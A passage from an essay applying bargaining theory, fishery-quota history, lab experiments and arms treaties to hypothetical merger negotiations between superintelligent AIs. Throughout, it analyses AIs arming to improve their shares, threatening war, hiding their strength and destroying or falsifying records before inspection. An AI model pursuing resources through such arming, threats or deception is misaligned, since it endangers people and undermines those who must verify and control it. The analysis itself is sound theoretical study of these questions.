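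*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) models this formally. Two players take turns proposing how to divide one unit, and each round of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor β. A player who has just refused an offer can leave and collect an outside option. If neither option is worth more than β/(1 + β), the player who makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + β), as if the options didn't exist. With β at 0.9, the first player gets 52.6% and the second gets 47.4%. The second player still gets 47.4% if its outside option is worth 30%, but gets 55% if the option is worth 55%. As the rounds become shorter and β approaches 1, the division without outside options approaches an equal split.

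Powell's model of bargaining under the threat of force has the same structure, because force affects the terms only if one side is dissatisfied. Powell also applies the model to lawsuits, where only the plaintiff can expect to gain by going to court.

The prediction depends on when a party can leave. In the game above, a player can leave only after hearing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the talks. The economist Avner Shaked studied a version where players can leave as soon as the other side refuses their offer, as traders might when making quick deals by telephone. A player can then present an offer as final. The other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others, so the model no longer predicts a single division. Shaked's version may better describe two AIs that can exchange offers and launch attacks within seconds.

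### What people do with a better fallback

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the principle in a laboratory game of alternating offers in which a bargainer could leave for an outside option. They compared two predictions. "Split the difference" splits the surplus over the outside options equally, and "deal me out" is the limit rule. If 100 units were at stake and one side could leave with 30 while the other would get nothing, "split the difference" would predict 65 and 35, and "deal me out" would predict close to 50 and 50. The results fit "deal me out" better.

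Equal splits alone are weak evidence for the strategic argument, because people often split equally out of habit or fairness. Cases where one side's fallback is worth more than half the money are more informative. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) created many such cases in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* Subjects earned their fallback payoffs by doing a repetitive task, and about a quarter of the time one person's fallback exceeded half the money. In some pairs, both people made a single demand simultaneously, while other pairs exchanged proposals freely until a deadline.

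The standard theory for this setting predicts that an extra dollar of fallback raises a person's payoff by 50 cents, and that an extra dollar for the opponent lowers it by 50 cents. When neither person's fallback exceeded half the money, payoffs changed less than predicted if the pair could exchange proposals freely, and much less if they made simultaneous demands. When one person's fallback did exceed half and the pair could exchange proposals freely, payoffs changed about as much as predicted. This result counts against the limit rule, which would have given the stronger person only their fallback, whatever the opponent's was. But the argument for the limit rule depends on people having to choose to leave, and these subjects received their fallbacks automatically if time ran out.

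People sometimes accept even less than their fallback. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, in which one person could have had about 80% of the money without a deal and the other almost nothing. Many pairs still split the money equally. They bargained face to face and both had to sign a record of the agreement, which probably made it awkward to insist on more. In a 1985 experiment, Hoffman and Spitzer found that people exploited a strong position only if they had earned it and the instructions made clear that exploiting it was acceptable. A paperclip AI would not have these scruples unless someone had built them in.

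### When talks could collapse into war

The outside-option principle assumes that a war starts only if somebody chooses it. If the talks could also collapse into war by chance, the parties again split the surplus over their war payoffs. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, traced the difference to whether bargainers settle out of impatience or fear of a breakdown.

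Real talks could involve both pressures. Suppose the AIs get nothing from the disputed resources while they negotiate, both discount the future at a rate r per year, and the talks collapse into war at a rate λ per year. Never agreeing is then worth

λ/(λ + r)

times its war payoff to each AI, and this is the disagreement point. With war payoffs of 30 and 10 and equal rates, the disagreement point is 15 and 5, and the AIs settle on 55 and 45. If λ is 1% and r is 0.1%, the first AI gets about 59 units, nearly as much as if the two simply split the surplus over their war payoffs.

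This is a serious problem for the limit rule because an AI that plans over billions of years would have an r close to zero. Even a very small risk of accidental war could then outweigh its impatience. The two AIs would have to make accidents much rarer, for example by keeping their forces far apart during the talks.

### Threats by groups

When three or more parties bargain, some of them can leave together. Ray and Vohra's *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (2024) extends Nash's rule to this case. Each player has a disagreement payoff, which it gets if no group forms. Each group has threats, which are the payoffs its members could get by leaving. A group blocks a deal if all its members would gain by leaving. Among the deals that no group would block, Ray and Vohra's rule selects the one that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over their disagreement payoffs. Nash's rule measures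 gains the same way. The groups' threats rule out some deals but aren't subtracted when calculating gains.

Suppose three AIs can produce 100 units together, the first two could produce 80 without the third, and no other group could produce anything. The first two would reject an equal division because it gives them only 66.7 units in total. If the pair could divide their 80 units however they liked, Ray and Vohra's rule would give the three AIs 40, 40 and 20, so the pair would get just enough to keep them from leaving. The pre-kernel, an older rule that builds threats to leave into each party's bargaining position, gives 45, 45 and 10.

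Ray and Vohra then ask how the pair would actually divide its 80 units. Under the same rule, each member would take 40, so an AI that already has 40 gains nothing by leaving. Only one member of the pair therefore needs to receive 40, and the result is either 40, 30 and 30 or 30, 40 and 30.

The rule follows from fairly standard conditions and a new one, the expansion axiom. The axiom applies when only two deals are possible, no group would block either, and the rule allows the first. It requires that there be some way to scale up every player's payoffs, using the same factors in both deals, so that the rule still allows the first deal when the threats stay the same.

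This excludes rules that subtract threats. For example, a rule might subtract one unit from each of the first two players' payoffs, to reflect what they could get as a pair, and then multiply the three results. It ranks the deals (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4) equally, since 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4 are both 4. If all payoffs double, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the rule prefers the second deal. The same happens whenever all payoffs grow by the same factor, because a fixed subtraction matters less when payoffs are larger.

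For two AIs, the theorem leaves the main question open. The only smaller groups are the individual AIs, and *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) allows what one party can get alone to be either subtracted or treated as a limit. If failing to agree means war, the parties have to subtract their war payoffs. If it means a peaceful stalemate that one of them would have to break by attacking, the war payoffs only limit which agreements are acceptable. The paper calls this distinction a detail, which is reasonable for a theory of larger groups, but in the example it determines whether the first AI gets 60 units or 50.

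The 2025 paper also proposes a "pragmatic ethic" for groups, which is to move as close to equal payoffs as possible without driving anyone to leave. Sometimes no deal can keep everyone in the group. In one of the paper's examples, three identical countries would each get about 3.46 from a joint agreement to control pollution. A country that left would get about 3.50, because it would benefit from the other two continuing to cooperate. Each country can therefore demand 3.50, but the agreement doesn't produce enough to give all three that much. Two AIs don't have this problem in a war over a fixed total, because their war payoffs can't add up to more than that total. Three AIs might, if one could stay out of a merger and still benefit from it.

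### When a war would destroy half of everything

If a war would destroy at least half of what two AIs have to divide, neither can gain from conquest under the limit rule. Let V be the total, δ the fraction that a war would destroy and p the first AI's chance of winning. If the winner takes whatever survives, the first AI's war payoff is p(1 − δ)V. This is more than an equal share, V/2, only if

p > 1/(2(1 − δ)).

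| Share of the total a war would destroy | Chance of victory needed to prefer war to an equal split | Most that conquest could add to a share of 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 50% | 50 |
| 20% | Over 62.5% | 30 |
| 40% | Over 83.3% | 10 |
| 50% or more | Impossible | 0 |

If a war would destroy half the resources, even an AI that is certain to win gets no more by fighting than it would from an equal split. This holds whatever its attitude to risk, because no outcome of the war gives it more than that. If the war would destroy less than half, risk aversion makes the AI more willing to accept an equal split. For example, if the war would destroy 20% and the AI's utility is the square root of its resources, it needs a 79% chance of victory before it will refuse the split.

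The effect on arming can be large. In the pooled model, two AIs with 100 units each spend 33.3 units on weapons under Nash's rule if a war would destroy half the pool. Under the limit rule they spend nothing, because weapons would shrink the pool without changing anyone's share of it. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas found the same threshold of one half for an unenforced norm of equal division.

The incentive to arm returns when war is less destructive. Suppose war would destroy 20% of a 200-unit pool, and each side's odds of winning equal the ratio of its arms to its rival's. If neither AI is armed, the first to build even a tiny arsenal can claim about 160 units. If both are armed, an AI needs more than 1.67 times its rival's arms to claim over half the pool, so 60% of the rival's arsenal is enough to protect an equal split. Two equally armed AIs would therefore both cut back until their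 arsenals were so small that a sudden build-up was worthwhile again, which means no fixed pair of arms levels is stable.

Even when arming for conquest is pointless, a weaker party can gain by making war more destructive. In the earlier scorched-earth example, an AI that was certain to lose had a war payoff of 0 and its rival had 80. The limit rule gives the losing AI 20 units. If it could do enough damage to bring its rival's war payoff below 50, it would get 50, so it would use as much as 30 units to acquire that ability. Under this rule, it would gain nothing by reducing the rival's war payoff further, or by reducing one that was already below 50.

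The parties therefore partly choose how destructive a war is. A stronger AI would look for ways to seize computers and factories intact, and a weaker one would rig them to explode. Nobody knows which would be easier for superintelligences. A war might destroy very little if one could take over another's systems by hacking them, or almost everything if each could burn its own stars before losing them.

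### Giving up strength

When a war would destroy less than half of the total, a strong party will accept an equal split only if it has committed not to use its strength. That commitment must hold throughout the merger. If a war would destroy 20 of 100 units and one AI disarmed first, the other's payoff from war would rise to about 80, and it could demand new terms.

Binmore studied a similar problem in trades between people who don't trust each other, such as two criminals exchanging heroin for money. They can hand over small amounts in turn, at a rate that never makes it worthwhile to stop and renegotiate. This requirement can constrain the exchange tightly. For example, suppose a firm's managers and workers gradually give up old privileges, and stopping would leave them stuck with the arrangement they had reached. Each stage must then divide the gains in the same proportion as the final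 deal, or one side could improve its terms by stopping partway.

Trading in small steps doesn't completely solve the problem. Suppose each step costs the giver one cent and is worth a dollar to the receiver. The last giver does better by keeping the cent. The other side can predict this, so it refuses to take the step before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first step. Binmore thinks real people can still trade this way because they don't care about a cent. An AI that values every paperclip might care about a loss that small, so it would need a way to enforce the last steps.

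Binding commitments can also undermine the limit rule. With war payoffs of 30 and 10, the rule gives each AI 50 units because the first AI's threat to fight for more isn't believable. If it can bind itself to fight unless it gets 60, its rival does better to accept 40 than to fight and get 10. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that if one player can commit to holding out for some share, the other can do no better than commit to the rest, so the theory no longer selects one division.

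A very small chance that someone has made such a commitment may do less damage. In *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), a buyer and a seller might each be committed to a fixed price. The buyer privately knows how much the good is worth to them and what they could get elsewhere. If there are enough kinds of buyer and commitment, then as the chance of commitment shrinks towards zero, the seller chooses a price below the larger of two amounts, the lowest outside option a buyer might have and half the lowest value a buyer might place on the good. The buyer then accepts at once or takes the outside option.

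Two AIs that can prove their commitments to each other would be in a different position, because such commitments could be common. If a war would destroy most of what they have, the limit rule works best when neither can make binding commitments. If a war would destroy little, they need to be able to promise not to attack, but must be unable to commit to attacking. A jointly controlled enforcement system might allow only the promises not to attack if each commitment required both parties' consent, since neither would agree to let the other threaten it. They would have to set up this system before either could make binding commitments alone.

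## Can arming be told apart from ordinary growth?

Two AIs that agree to ignore each other's weapons still have to agree on what counts as a weapon. Every threat-free baseline requires such a definition, because it has to leave some of each party's assets out of the disagreement point.

It matters whether a rule mistakes arming for growth or growth for arming. In the earlier example, two AIs would have 20 and 40 units alone and 100 if they merged, and they settle on 40 and 60. If the first builds a factory that adds 10 units to its output whether or not they merge, its baseline rises to 30, the total to 110 and its share to 50, so it keeps all 10 extra units. If the rule treats the factory as a weapon and leaves it out of the baseline, the first AI gets only 45 and its rival gets the other 5 units.

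Suppose the first AI instead builds a weapon that could take 10 units from its rival. If the rule treats the weapon as a factory, the baseline moves from 20 and 40 to 30 and 30, and the AIs settle on 50 each. The first AI gains as much as it would have from a factory, but the whole gain comes out of its rival's share.

### Assets that serve both purposes

Some technologies are easier to classify than others. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that a technology's civilian uses affect arms control mainly by limiting what states can learn about each other. They look at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and at how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy.

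Computing power falls between these cases, as Daley explains in *Proving the Negative* (2026). A large cluster of AI chips is a visible industrial site that needs power and cooling and depends on a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster may run permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Energy and industry raise the same difficulty, since a power plant can supply a car factory or a drone factory. A rocket that launches satellites can also carry a warhead. Even an AI's defensive work is ambiguous, because a system that finds security flaws in its own software can look for them in a rival's.

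### Where to draw the line

The parties could list the types of asset that don't count toward the baseline. If missiles are on the list and chips are not, an AI that wants a larger share will put its resources into chips that could help it win a war. Adding chips, power plants and rockets to the list prevents this. But the baseline then leaves out most of what an AI uses for production, and each party gives up half the gains from its own growth, as in the factory example.

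Another way to tell arming from growth is to ask why a party built something. Gauthier's proviso needs this test to separate chips an AI buys to use from chips it buys to weaken a rival. But the test favors AIs with a plausible civilian reason for building. A paperclip AI wants as much steel and energy as it can get, so it can honestly explain almost any expansion. An AI with a modest goal would struggle to justify the same factories.

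A cut-off date avoids questions of type and purpose. The parties count what each held on that date and ignore whatever they added later. This favors whoever was ahead then, including anyone who had already armed. An AI that was small on the date but growing quickly does badly. If the parties can predict the date, they also have a reason to build as much as possible before it.

The remaining option is to count only what each party would have built if it had never expected to bargain. This best fits the idea of a threat-free baseline, but nobody can observe it. The parties would have to estimate it from past growth and old plans, which each party could inflate.

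A United Nations carbon market had a similar problem. Factories that made a common refrigerant could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product. The credits were supposed to reward a reduction from what the factories would have emitted anyway, but they also gave the factories a reason to produce more of the gas. Inside Climate News (2021) reported that producers, most of them in China, made extra refrigerant as inefficiently as possible so they would have more HFC-23 to destroy. The European Union stopped funding the program in 2013, and global emissions of the gas soon passed their earlier level.

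### What happened when past use set future shares

Governments often divide fishing or pollution rights according to past use, a practice called grandfathering. *Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) analyzes how firms behave when they expect this. If a firm expects to receive θ permits for each ton it emits now, and values each future permit at v today, then every ton earns it θv on top of the usual profit. The firm therefore emits more than it would if it expected no regulation, and the excess grows with θ.

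*A Tale of Two Clams* (Brandt, 2005) compares two American fisheries, surf clam and ocean quahog, as a natural experiment. Both got tradable quotas in 1990. From the mid-1980s, surf clam fishers expected their quotas to depend on each vessel's past catch, while quahog fishers generally didn't expect quotas at all.

The median number of active surf clam vessels rose from 119 in 1980–1984 to 138 in 1985–1989, and fell to 56 once the quotas were in place. The total catch limit barely changed in this period. A moratorium had stopped new licenses in 1979, so owners could only bring idle vessels back into use, and the increase might have been larger than 16% with free entry. During the negotiations, productivity fell by 5.5% in the surf clam fishery and by 1.2% in the quahog fishery. This difference is weaker evidence than the vessel counts, because surf clam productivity had varied much more than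 that from year to year in the early 1980s.

The rush may have been larger among fishers of snapper and grouper in the Gulf of Mexico. *Did tradable quota rights really affect fleet size?* (Dakhlia and Marvasti, 2022) models which vessels would find it profitable to fish. It estimates that the hope of future quotas made each pound of fish worth about a dollar more to the person who caught it. Adding that dollar made the simulated fleet 40–50% larger in the years before the quotas, which brought it closer to the real one. However, this result depends on the dollar figure, which is a rough estimate.

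Rules like these also apply between states. *Rent-Seeking and Quota Regulation of a Renewable Resource* (Bergland, Clark and Pedersen, 2001) describes a 1962 agreement in which five nations divided the whale catch according to their past catches. The Soviet Union got considerably more than its past share because it was building up its whaling industry. The paper also cites a study of 11 fisheries in the northeast Atlantic. In three fifths of the cases, a nation's share in the first year of quotas was within two percentage points of its share in the last year of free fishing. A nation that expected this had a reason to catch more before quotas began.

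Not everyone who has worked with quotas thinks such rushes are common. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, the Canadian fisheries official David Bevan could not recall anyone investing in a bigger boat to get a bigger quota, and thought it would be too risky. That is one person's memory, but such an investment is risky because the rules may change before it pays off. The surf clam owners took less risk because they already had the vessels.

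### Earlier dates and unexpected ones

None of this research compares cut-off dates while keeping everything else the same. The quahog fishery is the best evidence that surprise helps, since its fishers didn't expect quotas and its productivity hardly fell. Brandt recommends setting the date before negotiations begin.

Fishing quotas in the Gulf of Mexico show why the two are hard to tell apart. An early plan would have based quotas on each fisher's best two years between 1990 and 1992, but Congress blocked new quota programs before the plan took effect. The government's final plan, announced in 2005, counted catches up to 2004, so fishers who had ignored the earlier dates and kept up their catches after 1992 benefited. The number of active vessels fell from 960 to 800 between 2004 and 2006, after catches stopped counting but before the quotas began. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 may explain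 part of the drop.

Costello and Grainger doubt that basing quotas on use before a past date still works well. Most people who use an unregulated resource now know that quotas may come, and often nobody has measured how much each of them used in earlier years. Governments also choose late dates when they could choose early ones. The European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and based the first permits on emissions from 2001 to 2004.

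A late date can encourage construction as well as use. China's limits on HFCs, a family of refrigerants, depended on a benchmark period from 2020 to 2022. China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) noted that some producers had sped up work on new plants to be ready for that period and compete for larger quotas. When China barred new capacity for five of these chemicals, it exempted projects that already had an approved environmental assessment, according to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*. Such an exemption rewards anyone who gets approval early, even if they haven't built anything.

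For AIs, it may be too late to choose a date that nobody expected. People have discussed mergers between AIs in public since at least 2008, so a system trained on public text could know that its capacity might one day determine its share. A date before those discussions began would be hard to game, but most of the AIs would have had no capacity then.

### Taking shares away from those who build

Expected rules can also encourage restraint. Chen and Li (2025), in *Carbon Markets in China*, found that firms cut their emissions early if they expected strict policies and increased them if they expected weak ones.

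Costello and Grainger propose using this effect through reverse grandfathering. Under their rule, every firm starts with the same number of free permits and loses some for its past emissions (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *The Benefits of Flipping Environmental Market Rules*, 2023). With the right penalty, firms would emit the socially best amount even before the regulation began. But the most productive firms might turn down the free permits, because they would have to cut emissions a lot to keep very few. They would do better to emit as much as they liked and buy permits later.

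A merger could likewise start from equal shares and reduce a party's share for each unit of recent growth in anything useful for war. The AI that gains most from building would then have the strongest reason to refuse to merge. A firm that refuses free permits still has to buy them on the market, but an AI that refuses to merge can fight with what it has built.

### When each side hides its strength

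The parties may not know how strong their rival is, which limits how far any deal can reward strength. Suppose two AIs have 100 units to divide, and a war would leave each with either 20 or 40, depending on what fighting costs it. Both values are equally likely, each AI's payoff is independent of the other's, and each AI knows only its own. They agree that each will report its war payoff and receive that amount plus half of whatever remains of the 100 units.

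An AI that reports 40 gets 10 units more than one that reports 20, whatever its rival reports. Because the two AIs always reach a deal, a weak AI that falsely reports 40 never ends up in the war in which it would get only 20. Both therefore report 40 and get 50 units each, regardless of their real strength.

The deal can reward real strength only if it sometimes fails. Suppose that when both AIs report a war payoff of 40, they go to war two thirds of the time. An AI with a war payoff of 20 now expects 45 units whether it lies or tells the truth, so it has no reason to lie. One with a war payoff of 40 expects 51.7, so the stronger AI now gets more. But even if both AIs report truthfully, they go to war in one case out of six.

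Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, proved a general version of this. In their model, two players know what every deal is worth to each of them and that disagreement is inefficient, but each player's disagreement payoff is private. If these payoffs are independent, no procedure that always produces an efficient deal can make a player's expected payoff depend on its own disagreement payoff. Otherwise, players would report whichever disagreement payoff brought them the most, regardless of their true one.

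If the payoffs are correlated, each report might serve as a check on the other, but not when the Pareto frontier is a straight line and every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible. On a straight frontier, one player's gain is the other's loss, so choosing what to report is a zero-sum game. Each player can guarantee itself a certain amount, and the two amounts add up to the whole. If a player did better than this with some disagreement payoff, its rival would on average get less than the rival's own guaranteed amount. So each player expects the same amount whatever its disagreement payoff is.

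The result covers two AIs that value every unit of resources equally, because their frontier is straight. It can fail if the payoffs are correlated and there are three or more players, or if the frontier is curved and each player has at least three possible disagreement payoffs. It also fails if the parties accept even a small chance of disagreement.

This favors threat-free baselines. A deal between two such AIs that always avoids war has to ignore hidden strength anyway, which weakens the objection that these baselines ignore strength. The AIs can also agree on a fixed split without revealing military secrets. But strength that both sides know about can still affect the split. If both know that a war would leave the first AI with between 55 and 65 units, they can agree to give it 65 whatever the exact number. An AI might therefore still gain by building weapons and showing them to its rival.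 Van Damme and Lang treat the disagreement payoffs as fixed, so their model doesn't cover parties that arm to improve them.

The result also doesn't settle whether both parties will take part. In the example, both AIs will accept any split that gives each at least 40 units, the most either could get from war. But if the war payoffs could be 60 and 20, 20 and 60, or 20 and 20, no single split guarantees 60 units to whichever AI is strong. If the procedure must produce a deal whatever the two AIs report, an AI that expects 60 from war may refuse to take part.

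### What an inspection would have to show

The theorem applies only while the disagreement payoffs are private, so the AIs could make it inapplicable by inspecting each other. To discount recent arming, they would need a complete inventory of what each side has now, including anything it has hidden. They would also need records of what each side had at the cut-off date, begun before that side had a reason to falsify them. They would then have to estimate how much each later addition increases production and how much it increases the chance of winning a war.

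Daley considers a much simpler check, whether a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation. Even for this, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily it uses them, as well as the network traffic and the training work itself. That information would also reveal how quickly a state could mobilize its computing power and which sites do national-security work. *Dual Use Deception* points out that states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections when they can't easily tell military from civilian uses.

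Each side might fear that its rival will use what it learns from inspections to win a war if the talks fail. Daley proposes inspection systems that pass on only the answer to the agreed question and let the inspected party check what the systems collected, but nobody knows whether these would work against a determined state. Inspectors who count chips will also miss software improvements, which can make the same hardware more capable. If an AI's most important new weapon is an algorithm, inspectors may find no new buildings or machines.

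Two AIs that merge could leave the inspection to their successor. They would agree on the formula for discounting recent arming, hand over their records and forces, and let the successor calculate the weights. By then, neither side could use the other's secrets against it. But each would have to join before knowing its exact weight, and could destroy or alter its records before handing them over. An AI that had recently armed would also expect a large discount, and would refuse to merge if it expected more from a war.

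## Do people arm and threaten when they expect to bargain?

American surf clam fishers started using idle boats again because they expected their catches to count towards future quotas. If the models of arming are right, people who expect to bargain should similarly acquire weapons to get a better deal. In laboratory experiments with small sums of money, people do buy arms, and they fight more often than theory predicts. There is much less evidence that they arm to improve the deal they get.

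### How much strength changes a bargain

In a 2013 experiment by Sieberg and colleagues, pairs of students bargained over $10. One student made a demand. If the other refused, the sum shrank to $9 and the other student made a counteroffer. If the first student refused the counteroffer, a random draw determined who won the $9, and both paid $2 for the fight. Both knew the first student's chance of winning, which was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. In theory, the opening demand should be $1 when that chance is 20% and rise by $2 at each step, and nobody should ever fight.

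Demands rose with the odds, but less steeply than that. About a quarter of the bargains ended in a fight, and unequal odds made little difference. A model in which people sometimes make mistakes, mostly when they lose little by it, fits much of this pattern. Superintelligences would presumably make fewer such mistakes, so we can learn little about them from this conflict rate.

In an experiment with 288 participants, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that the effect of unequal strength can depend on how people bargain. Pairs bargained over a prize of 549 points, and if they failed to agree, they competed for it by spending points on effort. One person got more effort for each point and was expected to win about 56% of the time in the nearly equal pairs and 78% in the unequal ones. In some sessions, the computer proposed a division,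 which took effect only if both people accepted it. In others, both people named a demand at the same time, and they fought if the demands added up to more than the prize.

| Share of bargains that ended in a fight | Nearly equal strength | Unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| The computer proposes a division | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Both people name a demand | 26.9% | 53.2% |

The computer proposed dividing the prize in proportion to each person's predicted chance of winning, which is Alexander's rule and here gives the same shares as Nash's. Both people could expect more from accepting than from fighting, yet about a third of the bargains failed, and the weaker person refused more often. Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people will give up money for a chance to end up ahead of their opponent. An AI that values only thumbtacks has no reason to care whether its rival has more of something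 else.

When both people named demands, each had to guess what the other would ask for, and a wrong guess could start a fight. Agents that can predict each other would avoid this problem. When unequal pairs did agree, the weaker person often got almost the whole surplus. In theory, the contest was worth about 332 points to the stronger person and 27 to the weaker, so the stronger got little more from agreeing than from fighting. This split is close to the limit rule, but a preference for more equal shares would have a similar effect.

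### Buying arms before settling

Both of these experiments fixed the strength of the two sides. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues instead let 108 students arm first. Each pair contested a prize of 100 units in every round, and each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another. Each student bought up to five weapons and saw what the other had bought. The two then chose, once for the whole match, whether to settle or fight.

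The two sides could settle and split the prize in proportion to their weapons, but then both had to keep paying for those weapons in every round. The winner of a fight took whatever survived it, kept that prize in all later rounds and paid for weapons only once.

| What a fight destroys | Price of a weapon | Weapons predicted per person | Weapons bought per person | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
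| 10 units for each weapon | 10 | 2 | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| 10 units in total | 10 | 5 | 3.85 | 72.4% |
| 10 units for each weapon | 30 | 1 | 1.99 | 55% |
| 10 units in total | 30 | 3 | 2.65 | 69% |

In the first row, the average pair spent about 61 units on weapons in the first round to contest a prize of 100. At the higher price, pairs spent more than the prize was worth in a round. The rules encouraged this, because a student who would have lost money in a match got zero instead. Either person could start a fight alone, so fights were probably more common than the last column implies.

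The students bought fewer weapons and settled more often when weapons made fights more destructive. The pooled model also predicts less arming when war is more destructive. When a fight always destroyed the same amount, better-armed students were more likely to choose one, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. When each weapon added to the destruction, being better armed made no difference to that choice.

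This design comes close to a value handshake with weights set by the odds of victory. The main difference is that the cost of staying armed gave the students a reason to fight that a completed merger would remove. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much rivals would arm before a merger than about whether they would refuse to merge.

Some people also fight when settling would earn them more on average. McBride and Skaperdas charged each subject a fixed fee for arms, so the only choice was whether to settle or fight. In one-round matches, each person could expect 20 points from settling and 5 from fighting, but only 51% of pairs settled. When each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another, which made fighting the better choice, 8% of pairs settled.

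### Weapons that win nothing

In these contests, weapons or effort won a larger part of the prize. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, instead tested weapons that could only destroy. In each of 12 rounds, two people earned money separately and could each buy one "rocket" for one Australian dollar. Whoever had more rockets could pay $1.50 to wipe out the other's past earnings and 90% of their future ones. The attacker gained nothing, so selfish players should never strike or buy rockets.

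Participants armed themselves and threatened each other. Each person spent an average of $7.22 out of a possible $12 on rockets, and 13 of 29 pairs ended in a strike. When one person began half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equally armed, 21 of 30 pairs ended in a strike. When the rockets were hidden from the other person, only 3 of 29 pairs did, though people spent about as much on rockets. People seem to have bought them mostly out of fear.

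A further version tested whether people would also use rockets to bargain. One person again began half a rocket ahead, but each round the pair could divide $7 if their demands totaled $7 or less. Otherwise, each person received only what they had earned separately in that round, between $1.70 and $3.40. Among the pairs that stayed at peace, 89.3% of the bargains gave each person half. Each extra rocket was associated with a demand only about three cents higher. People spent $3.27 on rockets, compared with $2.43 in the version without bargaining, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 7 of 26 pairs ended in a strike, since an attacker would also have lost a trading partner.

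So these people made little use of their power to hurt when bargaining for better terms. But unlike Nash's players, who are bound to carry out their threats, they couldn't commit to striking if the other refused, and a strike would have cost them money. An AI that can commit to a punishment would have a much stronger threat. In the experiment by Heinicke and colleagues, though, people facing the "nuclear option" did earn less, even though its owner couldn't commit to using it.

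The strong habit of splitting equally may also have made rockets useless for bargaining. In the formula bp + (1 − b)/2, b measures how much weapons count in a division. Skaperdas points out that when the rule is uncertain, b can also stand for the chance that the parties will divide by the odds of victory rather than equally. If each side pays for arms from separate funds and the prize is 100 units, each spends 25 on arms when b is 1 but 2.5 when b is 0.1. None of these experiments tests this directly by letting people arm under several division rules and comparing what they spend.

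### How much a binding offer saves

A binding settlement reached before a fight can prevent most of the spending on it. In an experiment reported in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013), two people competed for a prize of 60 units, and each one's chance of winning equaled their share of the total spending. In two of the three versions, one person could first offer the other a payment to stay out. Accepting a binding offer ended the dispute, but someone who accepted a non-binding offer could keep the money and still fight.

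| | No offers | Non-binding offers | Binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that avoided a fight | None | 14% | 68% |
| Spending per person in a fight | 29.3 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
| Average spending per pair, including peaceful pairs | 58.6 | 41.3 | 17.2 |

Without offers, the average pair used up 98% of the prize's value, about twice what theory predicts. Binding offers cut this to 29%, mostly because fewer pairs fought. Those who did fight spent nearly as much as before. Non-binding offers also reduced the loss, although in theory nobody should make them. Some people who accepted one didn't fight, and those who fought spent somewhat less.

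People still refused 32.5% of the binding offers. The refused offers averaged 23.3 units, while those who fought gained an average of only about 3.5. Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that some people enjoy winning for its own sake, and that others resent an opponent who got the right to make the offer by chance. An agent that only wants resources is unlikely to have either motive.

The timing matters more for a value handshake. These subjects spent nothing until talks had failed, so a binding deal could save the money. Kimbrough and Sheremeta warn that their results may change if people invest in arms first. Two AIs that meet unarmed and can sign a contract at once would be in these subjects' position, while two that armed before they met would be closer to the students in *The Costs of Conflict*, who had already paid for weapons when they chose whether to settle. Neither experiment let people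 sign a limit on arms before buying them.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The long-run limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 tons for Japan, and 175,000 tons each for France and Italy.

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, wanted the ratios to follow existing strength, and counted unfinished ships by how much work had been done on them. This favored the United States, which had the largest building program. Japan disputed the method and asked for 70% of the American tonnage. It settled for 60%, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions and knew it could accept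 60%.

A finished ship was worth more at the talks than an unfinished one. Hughes's plan would have scrapped the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as incomplete. Japan insisted that it was complete, kept it and gave up an older ship. To preserve the balance, the United States then finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. Adjustments like these weaken the incentive to arm, because when one party gains a ship, its rivals can claim more too.

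But the treaty isn't good evidence that states arm to improve their shares. Congress had authorized the American program in 1916, long before anyone called the conference. Historians disagree about how much the unfinished fleet helped Hughes. It threatened Britain and Japan with a race they could hardly afford, but Congress was reluctant to pay for finishing it, and all three governments wanted to save money.

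The signatories scrapped many ships and stopped most new battleship construction for years. They went on competing in cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A dissatisfied party could not leave a merger, so the parties might fight harder over the initial ratios than these governments did.

### Bargaining chips in the SALT talks

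American officials openly defended some weapons programs as bargaining chips, worth funding because the Soviet Union would give something up to stop them. The argument became common during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969.

The main example was Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. It survived in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, and the Nixon administration then argued that canceling it would weaken the American position at the talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, later reduced to one, so the United States gave up most of the system it had planned. By then it had already spent money on construction. It abandoned a partly built site in Montana, and it completed one in North Dakota but shut it down within months.

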